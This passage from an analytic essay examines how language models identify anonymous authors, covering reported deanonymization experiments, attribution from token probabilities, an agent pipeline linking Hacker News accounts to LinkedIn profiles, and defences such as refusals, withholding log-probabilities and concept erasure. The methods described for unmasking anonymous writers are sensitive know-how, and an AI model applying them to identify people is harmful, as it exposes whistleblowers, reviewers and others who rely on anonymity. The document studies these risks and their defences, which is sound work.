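Only 106 of the journal reviews contain a self-citation. The figures in the last column are low partly because a detector labelled about half of all the journal reviews as AI-written, and the models could name the human reviewer for only 1–4% of those. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the study with public weights, named 5% of the ICML reviewers.

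On Reddit, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of comments and Opus 5.5 for 17%. Fable 5.2 was right 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 13% of the time for those with 1 to 50 posts. Accuracy also varied between forums, from 79% on one about the programming language C++ to 13% on one about anthropology.

Fame mattered just as much for fiction. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed every story by a writer with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. Longer stories were also easier to attribute.

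The results for Opus 5.5 are the least likely to be affected by memorisation, because all the public texts appeared after its release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten days after Desai and colleagues finished collecting the texts. Fable's stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but a cutoff usually describes only the first stage of training.

### How much the confidence levels show

A model that must always give a name will often be wrong, so it matters whether its confidence separates good answers from guesses. Fable 5.2's confidence did. On the public texts, the model was right 27% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 17%. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

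That quarter would contain about four-fifths of its correct answers. A user could therefore treat anything below 25% as "author unknown", which deals with much of the difficulty of an open-ended list. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 80%, compared with 0.4% for Opus 5.5, 3.3% for Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the most confident model on average and was very inaccurate.

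Answers about well-known people were also more stable. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, it was right all five times for 93% of comments by the most familiar users and 0.4% of comments by completely unfamiliar ones.

### Familiarity with the name

To measure familiarity, Desai and colleagues gave a model only a name or username and asked it to rate how well it knew the person's writing or work on a scale from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories and 78% of journal reviews by people it rated as well known, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown.

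On Reddit, the rating predicted which accounts Opus 5.5 could identify better than posting activity did, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.78. For the ICML reviewers, Desai and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text. The correlation with Fable 5.2's success was 0.31 for that count and 0.13 for the number of papers a reviewer had published.

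Exposure in the training data is the simplest explanation for success at naming authors, and it clearly distinguishes naming from in-context conditioning, where a single page by an unknown person can be enough to pick them out of ten candidates. The evidence doesn't prove that exposure causes success, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data, and people with familiar names may also have more distinctive interests.

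More reasoning before answering helped most with Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated "a little familiar". Its accuracy on this group, which has only 19 accounts, rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. Desai and colleagues also give a final figure of 44%, apparently for the comments that the model answered at both settings. Accuracy barely changed for very familiar users, from 88% to 89%, and rose from zero to 8% for unfamiliar ones.

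Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall obscure facts more than famous ones. Reasoning could also help a model combine clues. One journal reviewer mentions being "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and takes a specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier. According to Fable 5.2's explanation, the position narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and the spelling and phrasing ruled out most of them.

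### Subject matter and wording

That example relies on the reviewer's subject as well as their writing, and Desai and colleagues tested how well a model could identify authors from the subject alone. They took 34 recent papers that the AI detector had labelled as human-written. Given five keywords, Opus 5.5 suggested two researchers who worked on the problem, and one of them was an author in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract. When it had the full text and had to name an author, it named one correctly for 76% of the papers.

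So for about half of these papers, the model can name the author just by knowing who works on what, without recognising anybody's writing. The full text contains more of the author's prose, but also more technical detail and more references, so the improvement from 53% to 76% doesn't have to come from style.

The models' explanations mention both style and content, but they are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Desai and colleagues had four models' explanations of ICML reviews checked against web searches, and the searches supported 96% of the verifiable claims. This looks better than Piper's experience, but an explanation can be entirely true and still leave out whatever led the model to the name.

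Rewriting gives better evidence because it changes the wording and keeps the content. Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite texts to make their authors less identifiable without changing the meaning, then tested whether Opus 5.5 and Argon could still name the authors.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by the team | Both | 41% | 15–16% |
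| Journal reviews | Both | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Stories | Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

Accuracy fell by more than 60% on the private reviews, so the original wording must have contributed a lot. It fell by only about 10% on papers, as we would expect if the models mostly used the research topic.

AI rewriting is therefore an unreliable defence, especially for well-known writers. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it named the right author for 32 before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards. Removing revealing details as well might protect a writer better, but might stop them from saying what they wanted to. Other defences are also limited, because the models rarely refuse to answer, and deleting old posts from the web does not change a model already trained on them.

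### Matching facts instead of writing

An investigator can also use an LLM to find someone whom the model can't identify from its training alone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent a summary of a person's posts on the technology forum Hacker News, after removing names and other direct identifiers. The agent searched the web for someone who matched the summary. It found 226 of 338 people (67%), and 90% of its identifications were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

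These people had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to stay anonymous. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 who had discussed their past research, although the researchers could check these matches only by hand.

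Lermen and colleagues then built a method that works without web search. An LLM extracts facts, interests and writing habits from each account, an embedding search finds similar profiles, and an LLM compares the closest ones and estimates its confidence. At a confidence threshold where 99% of matches were correct, the method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. Without the LLM comparison step, it linked 4.4%.

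Writing style can't have contributed much to those matches, because a LinkedIn profile is mostly a list of jobs and qualifications. The method depends on facts such as where someone studied or which programming languages they use. A writer could therefore be easy to find this way even if they were hard to identify by likelihood attribution and no model had learned about them in training.

### Evidence for the by-product thesis

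The experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Ackerman and Panickssery support the claim that a model's probabilities can identify authors even when its answers can't. Self-recognition is an especially easy case because the model computing the perplexity is also the author. But both results show that we can't infer from a model's poor answer to "who wrote this?" that its probabilities lack information about authorship.

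Desai and colleagues' results mainly show what the models had been exposed to and could recall. Probably nobody trained these models specifically to name authors, in which case naming is also a by-product of ordinary training. But the models could have learned many of the associations as facts about who studies what. The study also didn't measure log-probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the text was more predictable under the right author's name. DeepSeek would be a good test, since its weights are public and its answers were so poor. If its probabilities favoured the right ICML reviewers, they would contain information about authorship that was missing from its answers.

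Desai and colleagues come closest to connecting naming with prediction in an experiment on imitation. They gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, asked it to write two comments in that person's style, and then asked it who had written each one. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, and for 4% of 219 accounts that it rated as familiar but could not identify from real comments.

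This suggests that for some people, the model has learned an association that works both from the name to the writing and from the writing to the name. The low figure for the other familiar accounts is harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 may have learned those usernames without learning how the people write. Or it may have imitated them well but failed to recognise the result, just as it failed to recognise their real comments.

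## What can refusals prevent when token probabilities are available?

A developer can train a model to refuse when someone asks who wrote an anonymous text. This can prevent naming, because the name has to appear in the model's answer. Anyone who can see the token probabilities can still use likelihood attribution, which doesn't require the model to answer a question.

### Answers and probabilities

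A program writes an answer by repeatedly using the model's probabilities to pick a token and add it to the text. Refusal training changes those probabilities, so that after "Who wrote this review?" the model is more likely to begin "I can't help with that" and less likely to begin with a name. A refusal is therefore a kind of output. OpenAI's *Create a model response* specifies that the model's output message in the company's main programming interface can contain either ordinary text or a refusal.

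When scoring, the program reads the probabilities of tokens already in the prompt, without having the model write anything. Hu and colleagues' scoring prompts also contain no question that a model could refuse to answer.

Refusal training can still change the probabilities, since it adjusts the weights that compute them. But chat-tuning, the stage when developers usually teach refusals, made the Llama models only somewhat worse at attribution, and they remained far better than chance.

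Access to each model's weights determined which methods Hu and colleagues could use. They computed log-probabilities only with Llama models, which they ran with their own copy of the weights. They could only question GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has not released. They preferred probabilities partly because an LLM's answers may disagree with its "internal thinking".

### Four levels of access

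| Access | What the user can see | Is likelihood attribution possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Every probability, for any text | Yes |
| Probabilities for supplied text | The probability of each token in the user's text | Yes |
| Probabilities for top output tokens | The probabilities of the model's own words and a few alternatives | Only in part |
| Text only | What the model writes | Not directly |

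With open weights, a user can run the model privately. They can measure the probability it assigns to a disputed text when that text follows a sample of each candidate's writing, or they can fine-tune a separate copy on each candidate's writing. Radvand and colleagues list Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma among the model families that allow this.

If a provider keeps the weights private but returns probabilities for supplied text, the user can still compare writing samples in the prompt. The method uses only the total probability of the text, so the user doesn't need the probability of each token.

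The third level discloses much less. Suppose the model continues a sentence with *while*, and the interface lists the probabilities of *while* and four alternatives. If the disputed text has *whilst* there instead, and the list omits it, the user learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the least probable word listed. Likelihood attribution adds up the log-probabilities of every word in the disputed text, including the improbable words, where candidates often differ most.

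A user with text-only access can ask the model for a name or a comparison, and for its confidence in words, but has no log-probabilities to add up. However, Radvand and colleagues show that enough samples of a model's output can replace its exact probabilities in their statistical tests, so restricted interfaces can reveal more than they appear to.

### What providers offered at the end of 2026

OpenAI's two most capable models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave users no log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, log-probabilities are unavailable when a model reasons before answering, and these two models can't run with reasoning turned off. With reasoning off, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the third level of access, because OpenAI's main interface returns log-probabilities with the model's output but has no field for them in the format for text that the user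 supplies.

An older interface came closer to scoring supplied text. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes how it could repeat the user's prompt along with the model's continuation, and return log-probabilities for the chosen tokens and up to five of the most likely ones. The page doesn't specify whether these covered the repeated prompt. It names only three models, all old, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled all three to shut down on September 28, 2026. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, so they are presumably gone.

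OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which lets customers adapt a model to one person's writing. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

These changes may have nothing to do with protecting anonymous writers. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A plausible technical explanation is that a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the probability of each word in the answer depends on what it happened to write there, which makes the probabilities harder to interpret. Any gain in privacy is probably incidental, and OpenAI could reverse it for reasons equally unrelated to privacy.

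Radvand and colleagues report that Cohere's chat interface and, for some models, Google's standard Gemini interface return token log-probabilities, while Anthropic's interface for Claude and Google's Gemini Live do not. The Cohere and standard Gemini interfaces exist to generate replies, so their log-probabilities are presumably for the model's own words, which is again the third level.

### How often models refuse to name an author

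Of the models that Desai and colleagues asked to name authors, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but they did so for under 2% of documents, counting both written refusals and replies that the provider blocked. Including answers of "anonymous", Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of documents and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%. The counts behind these percentages imply a total of roughly 2,700 documents, so the percentages seem to exclude the 15,136 ICML reviews.

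Only 50 of Fable 5.2's 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mention privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. Most of the "anonymous" answers cite a lack of evidence.

The blocked replies were mostly about people who weren't anonymous. Signed journal reviews account for 20 of the 24 blocks on Fable 5.2 and 28 of the 30 on Opus 5.5. A filter may have reacted to the subject of some reviews, such as a dangerous pathogen, rather than to the request for a name.

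The prompt's wording may also have reduced refusals. Desai and colleagues told the models to give their best answer even when unsure, which discourages refusals due to weak evidence.

Refusals also depended heavily on how the request reached the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, or 26%. Through the programming interface, the same model gave no answer for 14, or 1.1%. The difference presumably comes from the instructions or filters around the model. Desai and colleagues, who told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing, take this as evidence that developers could already make their models refuse more often.

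### What more refusals would achieve

More frequent refusals would mainly stop casual users. Anyone curious about an anonymous post can paste it into a chatbot and ask who wrote it, without programming, writing samples or a list of suspects. Likelihood attribution takes more effort, because the user has to think of candidates and collect their writing. Someone who would ask a chatbot on impulse might not bother to do that.

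Refusals would also protect people from false accusations, since even Fable 5.2 was wrong or named nobody for most of the public texts. Its wrong guesses usually come with low stated confidence, but an angry user may ignore that.

It is hard to decide when a model should refuse. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new short story from the *New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence. The magazine had printed her name with the story, so the answer exposed nobody. But a model that sees only the text can't tell whether it comes from a magazine or from a whistleblower's private letter. If it always refuses, it can't help a scholar identify who wrote an unsigned Victorian essay. If it refuses only when the text seems sensitive, it will fail to protect many people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as the reviewer of a conference paper.

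The model could name authors who are long dead or widely published and refuse for everyone else. This rule would be easier to apply, but it could expose established authors who write anonymously, and these models identify established authors most reliably.

### Withholding or coarsening the probabilities

Refusals don't affect how a model scores text, so a provider that wants to prevent likelihood-based attribution has to restrict access to token probabilities. Withholding them prevents this kind of attribution with that provider's model, but it also takes them away from people who use them for other purposes.

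In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes having the model sort items into categories and using log-probabilities as a "lightweight" measure of confidence. A program can accept a label that the model gives a probability of 0.99 and send one with a probability of 0.55 to a person to check. Without log-probabilities, the developer would have to ask the model how confident it is, which is a different measurement and may be less accurate.

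Researchers lose more when a model returns only its own writing, because they can't calculate a text's perplexity under that model. They therefore can't test whether the strongest closed models are better than open ones at predicting human authors or attributing texts. Forensic experts need numerical scores for calibration, and a chatbot's stated reasons are a poor substitute.

Closed models can also become unavailable. OpenAI scheduled an October 23, 2026 shutdown for the exact versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo that Hu and colleagues queried. After the shutdown, nobody can repeat that part of their experiment, though anyone with the Llama weights can still repeat the scoring.

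As a compromise, a provider could return probabilities for supplied text but round them heavily. This offers limited protection because attribution adds up log-losses over hundreds of tokens, and rounding errors largely cancel out in the sum. In the earlier example of two similar authors, the models differ by 0.05 bits per token with a standard deviation of 0.38. With exact values and independent tokens, attribution picks the wrong author for a 400-token text about 0.4% of the time. Rounding each token's log-loss to the nearest whole bit raises this to about 3%. With the same rounding, the error rate for an 800-token text is 0.5%.

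The same rounding would ruin the scores for the developer who wants to measure confidence. Any probability above about 71% would round to zero bits, or 100%, and anything between about 35% and 71% would round to one bit, or 50%. The program could no longer distinguish a label with a probability of 99% from one with 75%. Rounding therefore does more damage to someone who needs one accurate probability than to someone who needs the sum of several hundred.

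Rounding only the total for the whole text would be even less effective. In Hu and colleagues' example, the two candidates' totals would still be 7 nats apart after rounding to whole numbers.

### Monitoring and terms of use

A provider could instead leave the probabilities available and look for misuse. OpenAI's older interface lets a business attach an identifier for each of its end users, which OpenAI says can help it detect abuse. With such an identifier, a provider can suspend one person without cutting off everyone who uses the same app.

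Monitoring is better suited to detecting requests to name an author than requests to score text. The purpose is obvious when someone asks a model who wrote a forum comment, but a scoring request contains only two pieces of text, and a researcher measuring how well a model uses its context might send the same thing. Traffic volume doesn't help much either, because a case with ten suspects takes only ten short requests, while an ordinary evaluation may take thousands.

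Monitoring also requires a person or program to examine what users send, which is a drawback for a lawyer with a confidential document or a newspaper investigating a threat against one of its reporters. OpenAI has a "zero data retention" programme for organisations that don't want it to keep their data. But keeping less data makes it harder for a provider to notice a pattern across many requests or investigate a complaint afterwards.

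Terms of use have the same limits. A provider can forbid customers to unmask anonymous people, which gives it grounds to close accounts that break the rule. The rule may also deter companies from selling this as a service. But the provider still has to detect violations, and the rule needs exceptions for the legitimate work of historians and forensic experts.

### The reply from open models

The most common objection to restrictions is that anyone can download an open model. No provider sees the requests to a model running on the user's own computer, and no company can take back weights that people have already copied. Restricting one service would therefore only send determined users elsewhere.

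The strength of this objection depends on the method. The leading closed models are far better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at naming authors, so a refusal from one of them currently withholds an answer that this open model mostly can't provide.

DeepSeek's results may understate what open models can do, because it isn't the strongest open model. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had written a text, and which had come up with its ideas. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, got both right for 63% of documents. The best current closed models reached 91%, and GPT-5.2, a closed model from 2025, reached 59%. If naming authors follows the same pattern, open models could soon do what closed models did a year or so earlier. Refusals would then have delayed the identification of anonymous writers, which is useful but would do little to protect a post that stays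 on the web for decades.

The objection is much stronger for likelihood attribution. Hu and colleagues got their best results from open base models from 2024 or earlier, so scoring texts doesn't require the newest chatbot. Restricting access to the token probabilities of closed models therefore prevents little likelihood attribution, unless those models are far better at it than open ones.

Open models also make the restrictions less of a burden, but only for some legitimate users. A literary scholar or forensic expert can use any model that attributes accurately, so an open one will often be enough. The developer who wants to know the probability GPT-6.1 Sol assigned to its own label can't get it from another model.

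## What would prediction lose if a model could not use authorship?

Refusals and restricted access leave the ability to tell authors apart inside the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights can rely on neither, so protecting anonymous writers would mean removing the ability itself. That could mean several different things:

- The model doesn't name authors, even when a user asks it to.
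- Nobody can read a text's authorship from the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each token before making a prediction.
- The authorship of a writing sample has no effect on the probabilities of the text that follows it.

Only the last of these would reliably stop likelihood attribution, since a model that never names an author can still assign probabilities to text. Removing all information about the author from the model's representations would also work in principle, because the model computes its probabilities from them. But researchers test for this information by training a classifier to predict the author from the representations, and the classifier can miss information that the model's later layers still use.

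### The saving equals the evidence

Let $S$ be a writing sample and $X$ a later text by the same person. Their mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the sample reduces the log-loss on the later text:

$$I(S;X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(X\mid S)}{P(X)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many people and pairs of their texts. The ideal prediction is $P(X)$ without the sample and $P(X\mid S)$ after reading it, so the log-losses are $-\log_2 P(X)$ and $-\log_2 P(X\mid S)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expression in brackets, so a predictor that ignores samples loses $I(S;X)$ bits per text on average.

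An investigator can test whether a candidate wrote a disputed text by comparing the probability a model gives the text after a sample of the candidate's writing with the probability it gives without one. The same comparison measures how much the sample improves prediction. If a sample by the true author reduces an ideal predictor's log-loss by 12 bits on average, it also gives the investigator an average of 12 bits of evidence for that author. The true author's average lead over a rival is at least as large, because Gibbs' inequality implies that a sample by someone else can't lower the expected log-loss. A developer therefore can't remove this evidence and keep the improvement in prediction.

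The developer might let the model keep part of it. Let $T(S)$ be a summary of the sample that the model may still use, such as its topic and register (how formal or technical it is). Ignoring everything else in the sample costs

$$I(S;X\mid T(S))=I(S;X)-I(T(S);X)$$

If the sample saves 12 bits and its topic and register account for 9 of them, a model that can use only topic and register loses only 3 bits. But topic and register are still evidence of who wrote the text. Letting the model keep more information from the sample preserves more of its predictive accuracy but also allows more attribution.

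### What a sample can save at most

Suppose that a million people are equally likely to have written a text, and that their texts are independent once you know the author. Without a sample, the ideal prediction is a mixture of all their distributions:

$$P(x)=\sum_a \pi_a P_a(x)$$

Here $\pi_a$ is one in a million for every author. The sum can't be smaller than any of its terms, so the true author's distribution gives the text at most a million times the probability that the mixture does, a difference of at most 19.9 bits for the whole text. At best, a sample identifies the author exactly, so it saves at most 19.9 bits on average, or 0.02 bits per token over 1,000 tokens. Including everyone alive raises the limit only to about 33 bits.

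The cap doesn't grow with the text because the mixture adapts to the author. Of the two authors who differ only in how often they write *big* instead of *large*, A chooses *big* 80% of the time and B 50%. If both are equally likely, the mixture starts by giving *big* a probability of 0.65. After one *big*, Bayes' rule raises the probability that A is writing from 50% to 62%, and the probability of another *big* rises to 0.68. After ten in a row, A is 99% likely to be the writer and the probability of *big* is 0.80, almost the same as under A's own distribution. The mixture's total extra loss never exceeds 1 bit.

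The cap fails if the two texts share more than an author. If both are emails about the same meeting, the names and dates in the sample can save far more than 19.9 bits. A real LLM may also adapt more slowly than the ideal mixture, in which case a sample would help it for longer.

### A predictor that never adapts

An author-blind predictor may not adjust to who is writing, and in the strictest version it may not do so even within a single text. It can use the earlier words for grammar and subject, but it keeps the same weight on every author throughout:

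$$P_{\text{blind}}(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=\sum_a \pi_a\,P_a(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The ideal mixture replaces $\pi_a$ at each step with the probability that *a* is the author, given the text so far. In the example of *big* and *large*, the author-blind predictor gives *big* 0.65 every time. When A is writing, this adds an average of 0.078 bits per choice, or 7.8 bits over 100 choices. The mixture adds at most 1 bit over the same 100 choices.

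The table assumes that the author-blind predictor loses 0.05 bits per token, the gap used earlier for two similar authors.

| Length of text | Cost of ignoring the sample, at most | Cost of never adapting to the author |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.9 bits | 50 bits |
| 10,000 tokens | 19.9 bits | 500 bits |

For the shortest text, the cap of 19.9 bits makes no difference, because ignoring the sample can't cost more than ignoring the author altogether.

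### Why the cheaper removal is hard to enforce

A model barred from using authorship would lose much less predictive accuracy if it could still learn about an author from the text it is predicting, but not from anything else by the same person. This restriction is hard to apply because an LLM reads the sample and the disputed text as one sequence of tokens. The same habits help it predict the second half of a letter from the first half and the whole letter from an older one.

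A developer could put a marker between documents during training and teach the model to start afresh after each one. But a user could leave the marker out, or present the two letters as chapters of a book. Models also seem to adapt with little prompting, since Hu and colleagues' method stayed far above chance even when the prompt did not say that both texts had the same author.

To close this gap, the developer would have to stop the model from adapting to earlier writing in general, which would again make its predictions worse on every token. The model would also become worse at continuing a letter in the writer's own voice. If the weights are public, an investigator can fine-tune a copy on each candidate's writing instead of putting that writing in the prompt.

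### How much identification a small signal allows

Removing most of the evidence of authorship protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a developer removes 90% of it, reducing the gap between authors from 0.05 to 0.005 bits per token. Picking one person from a million then takes about 4,000 tokens instead of 400, provided the text supplies evidence at the average rate. This would protect someone who left a single comment but perhaps not someone who has kept a blog for years. The remaining signal changes perplexity by about 0.35%, so the developer could easily miss it when checking the model's log-loss.

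Evidence of authorship also accumulates across short texts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a Reddit experiment by Bao and Carpuat in which the right author was among the top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16. That experiment didn't test log-probabilities, but their evidence from separate comments would accumulate in the same way.

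### How much does knowing the writer help?

The theory predicts that knowing the author helps most at the start of a text. In *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents*, Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues (2004) found this pattern in papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS. Their model represents each author as a mix of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. They compared it with an ordinary topic model, which ignores authors, by giving both models some of a paper's words and measuring perplexity on the rest.

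When only a few words of the paper were available, the model given the author had lower perplexity, as expected from the mixture argument. With more of the paper available, the ordinary topic model had lower perplexity. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues explain that no two papers are exactly alike, so basing predictions on the author's earlier work eventually makes them less accurate. Information about the author would never make an ideal predictor worse on average, so the later result shows a limitation of this model.

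The same model could attribute papers fairly well. When Rosen-Zvi and colleagues used 400 topics and ranked 2,037 candidates by perplexity, the true author was on average in the top 20. They had removed very common words, including most of the function words that stylometry relies on, so the result reflects subject matter more than writing style.

In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) report a much larger gain. They built HaRT, a version of GPT-2 that keeps a summary of a person's earlier messages as it reads later ones. They trained it on Facebook posts and tweets by about 96,000 people and tested it on 2,000 others. HaRT's perplexity was 26.1, compared with 48.5 for an ordinary GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same collection, a difference of 0.89 bits per token.

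That is about 18 times the 0.05 bits assumed in the table, and authorship can't explain all of it. Soni and colleagues trained GPT-2 on one message at a time, so it began each message with no context, whereas HaRT could use thousands of tokens of earlier messages. These would reveal the current subject, recurring names and the usual format of a post. More history helped, but going from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens helped less than going from 2,000 to 4,000. To isolate the value of authorship, a researcher would need to give the model equally long histories by other people who post about the same things.

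### What erasing a concept has cost

Concept erasure removes information about a chosen attribute from a model's representations. Belrose and colleagues (2023) solve this problem for linear readers, which multiply each number in a representation by a fixed weight and add up the results. They prove that no linear reader can beat a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every category. Their method, LEACE, makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible.

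They applied it to LLMs one layer at a time, recomputing each layer from the edited one before it. Erasing part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters raised its log-loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing an equal number of randomly chosen directions left the loss at 0.69, so the increase didn't come just from editing the model. However, another erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so much of a measured increase can be due to the choice of method.

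Part of speech is an extreme case because grammar matters for almost every word. Erasing gender information had a much smaller effect. When Belrose and colleagues removed it from BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Authorship may matter as little as gender for most predictions, but it has far more categories. Equalising the averages of *k* categories can require removing up to *k* − 1 directions. A representation made of 768 numbers has only 768 directions, so in the worst case LEACE would erase everything with just 769 authors. Authors' averages presumably differ mostly along far fewer directions. Removing only those would preserve more of the model's ability to predict, but would leave a small authorship signal.

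Cues to authorship also seem to be widespread in these networks. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) studied encoders, which turn text into representations and don't predict the next token. Linear probes could recover features such as punctuation density and function-word frequency at every layer of every encoder, including one not trained for attribution. They point out that a model may not use a feature that a linear probe can find.

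Their results also show why one failed test is weak evidence that a model's representations have lost information about authorship. Two models started from the same encoder. The one that averaged its representations over the whole passage before comparing texts found 12% of the correct matches in its top 20 results, while the one that compared texts token by token found 49%.

### Attributes that survive removal

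A developer can also train a model to hide an attribute, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained one network on a task, such as predicting a tweet's sentiment, and a second network, the adversary, to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the first network's representations. Training penalised the first network whenever the adversary succeeded.

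The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier on the finished representations. In the table, "mention" is the task of predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

| Task and attribute | Attribute recovered, ordinary training | Attribute recovered, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, adversarial training |
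|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Task accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, but the new classifier performed better than chance in every case. Adversarial training had removed almost none of the information about gender. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, with task accuracy at 63.8%.

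Even a classifier with 56% accuracy on single tweets would reach about 89% by majority vote over 100 tweets by the same person, and about 99% over 400, if its errors were independent. Real errors aren't independent, since a dialect that causes one error will probably cause others, but combining tweets should still help. Race, gender and age are also broad groups, and a model that hides them may still reveal the habits that distinguish one member of a group from another.

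Stronger methods try to block nonlinear readers as well. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of representations match across categories, not just the averages. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains models with different weights on hiding the attribute, then measures how much of it leaks and how much usefulness remains. Its tests cover gender and race, which have few categories and plenty of labelled examples. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every possible reader without damaging the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

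### Keeping the topic and erasing the author

A developer would presumably want to erase the author but keep the topic. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this kind of erasure when a useful label and a sensitive one tend to occur together. A linear eraser can't hide the sensitive label both overall and within each category of the useful label without also destroying the linear signal for the useful one. Their experiments, however, use images rather than text.

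Suppose author A writes about baking 80% of the time and sailing 20% of the time, while author B does the reverse. Suppose also that some number in the model's representation is 1 higher for texts about baking than for texts about sailing. A's average is then 0.6 higher than B's because of topic alone. To make the averages equal and keep the topic signal, the eraser has to make A's texts score 0.6 lower than B's texts on the same topic. A test on the whole collection would show no difference between the authors, but anyone who compared only their texts about baking could tell them apart.

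After applying LEACE, He and colleagues found this kind of leakage in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. They propose a version that equalises the averages within each category. Applied to text, this version would hide the difference between two people who write about baking, at least from a linear classifier, but would still reveal that a text about baking is more likely to be by A. It also needs author and topic labels, and a developer has no author labels for anonymous writers.

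*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that erasing a concept completely from a representation removes at least the mutual information between the original representation and the concept. With a million equally likely authors, that minimum is at most about 19.9 bits per representation. If a developer keeps more information than this bound allows, each extra bit reveals at least one bit about the author. The bound may not be achievable, though, and the paper reports that in controlled tests existing methods either leaked a lot of information about the concept or destroyed all the useful information.

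### Changing the text instead of the model

Much recent work on hiding authorship rewrites the text rather than changing the model. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, have an LLM build a short profile of someone's style and then rewrite their text to suppress it. On blogs and reviews, this reduced the F1 score of attribution models by 60–70%. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) reports a 73.2% reduction on emails by seven Enron employees, which lowers the F1 score from 0.825 to about 0.22, compared with 0.143 for guessing. That paper didn't test attribution by LLMs or attackers who adapt to the defence.

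Ma and colleagues argue that rewriting each post separately isn't enough, because small habits that remain in every post can link them. Their method generates several versions of each post in an account, then chooses versions that make one group of the account's posts look less like another group and more like other people's posts. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, an LLM agent's reasons for attributing a text to an author determine what is rewritten.

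These tools can protect somebody before they publish, but they can't protect posts that are already public. A model can also still use any writing habits that remain in the rewritten text.

### Does the lost log-loss matter?

A model can become worse at prediction without becoming less useful. Chat-tuning probably worsens a model's predictions of reviews and blog posts, but developers do it because people want answers to questions. The equality between saving and evidence shows that removing attribution would increase a model's prediction loss in bits, but it doesn't show that users would notice.

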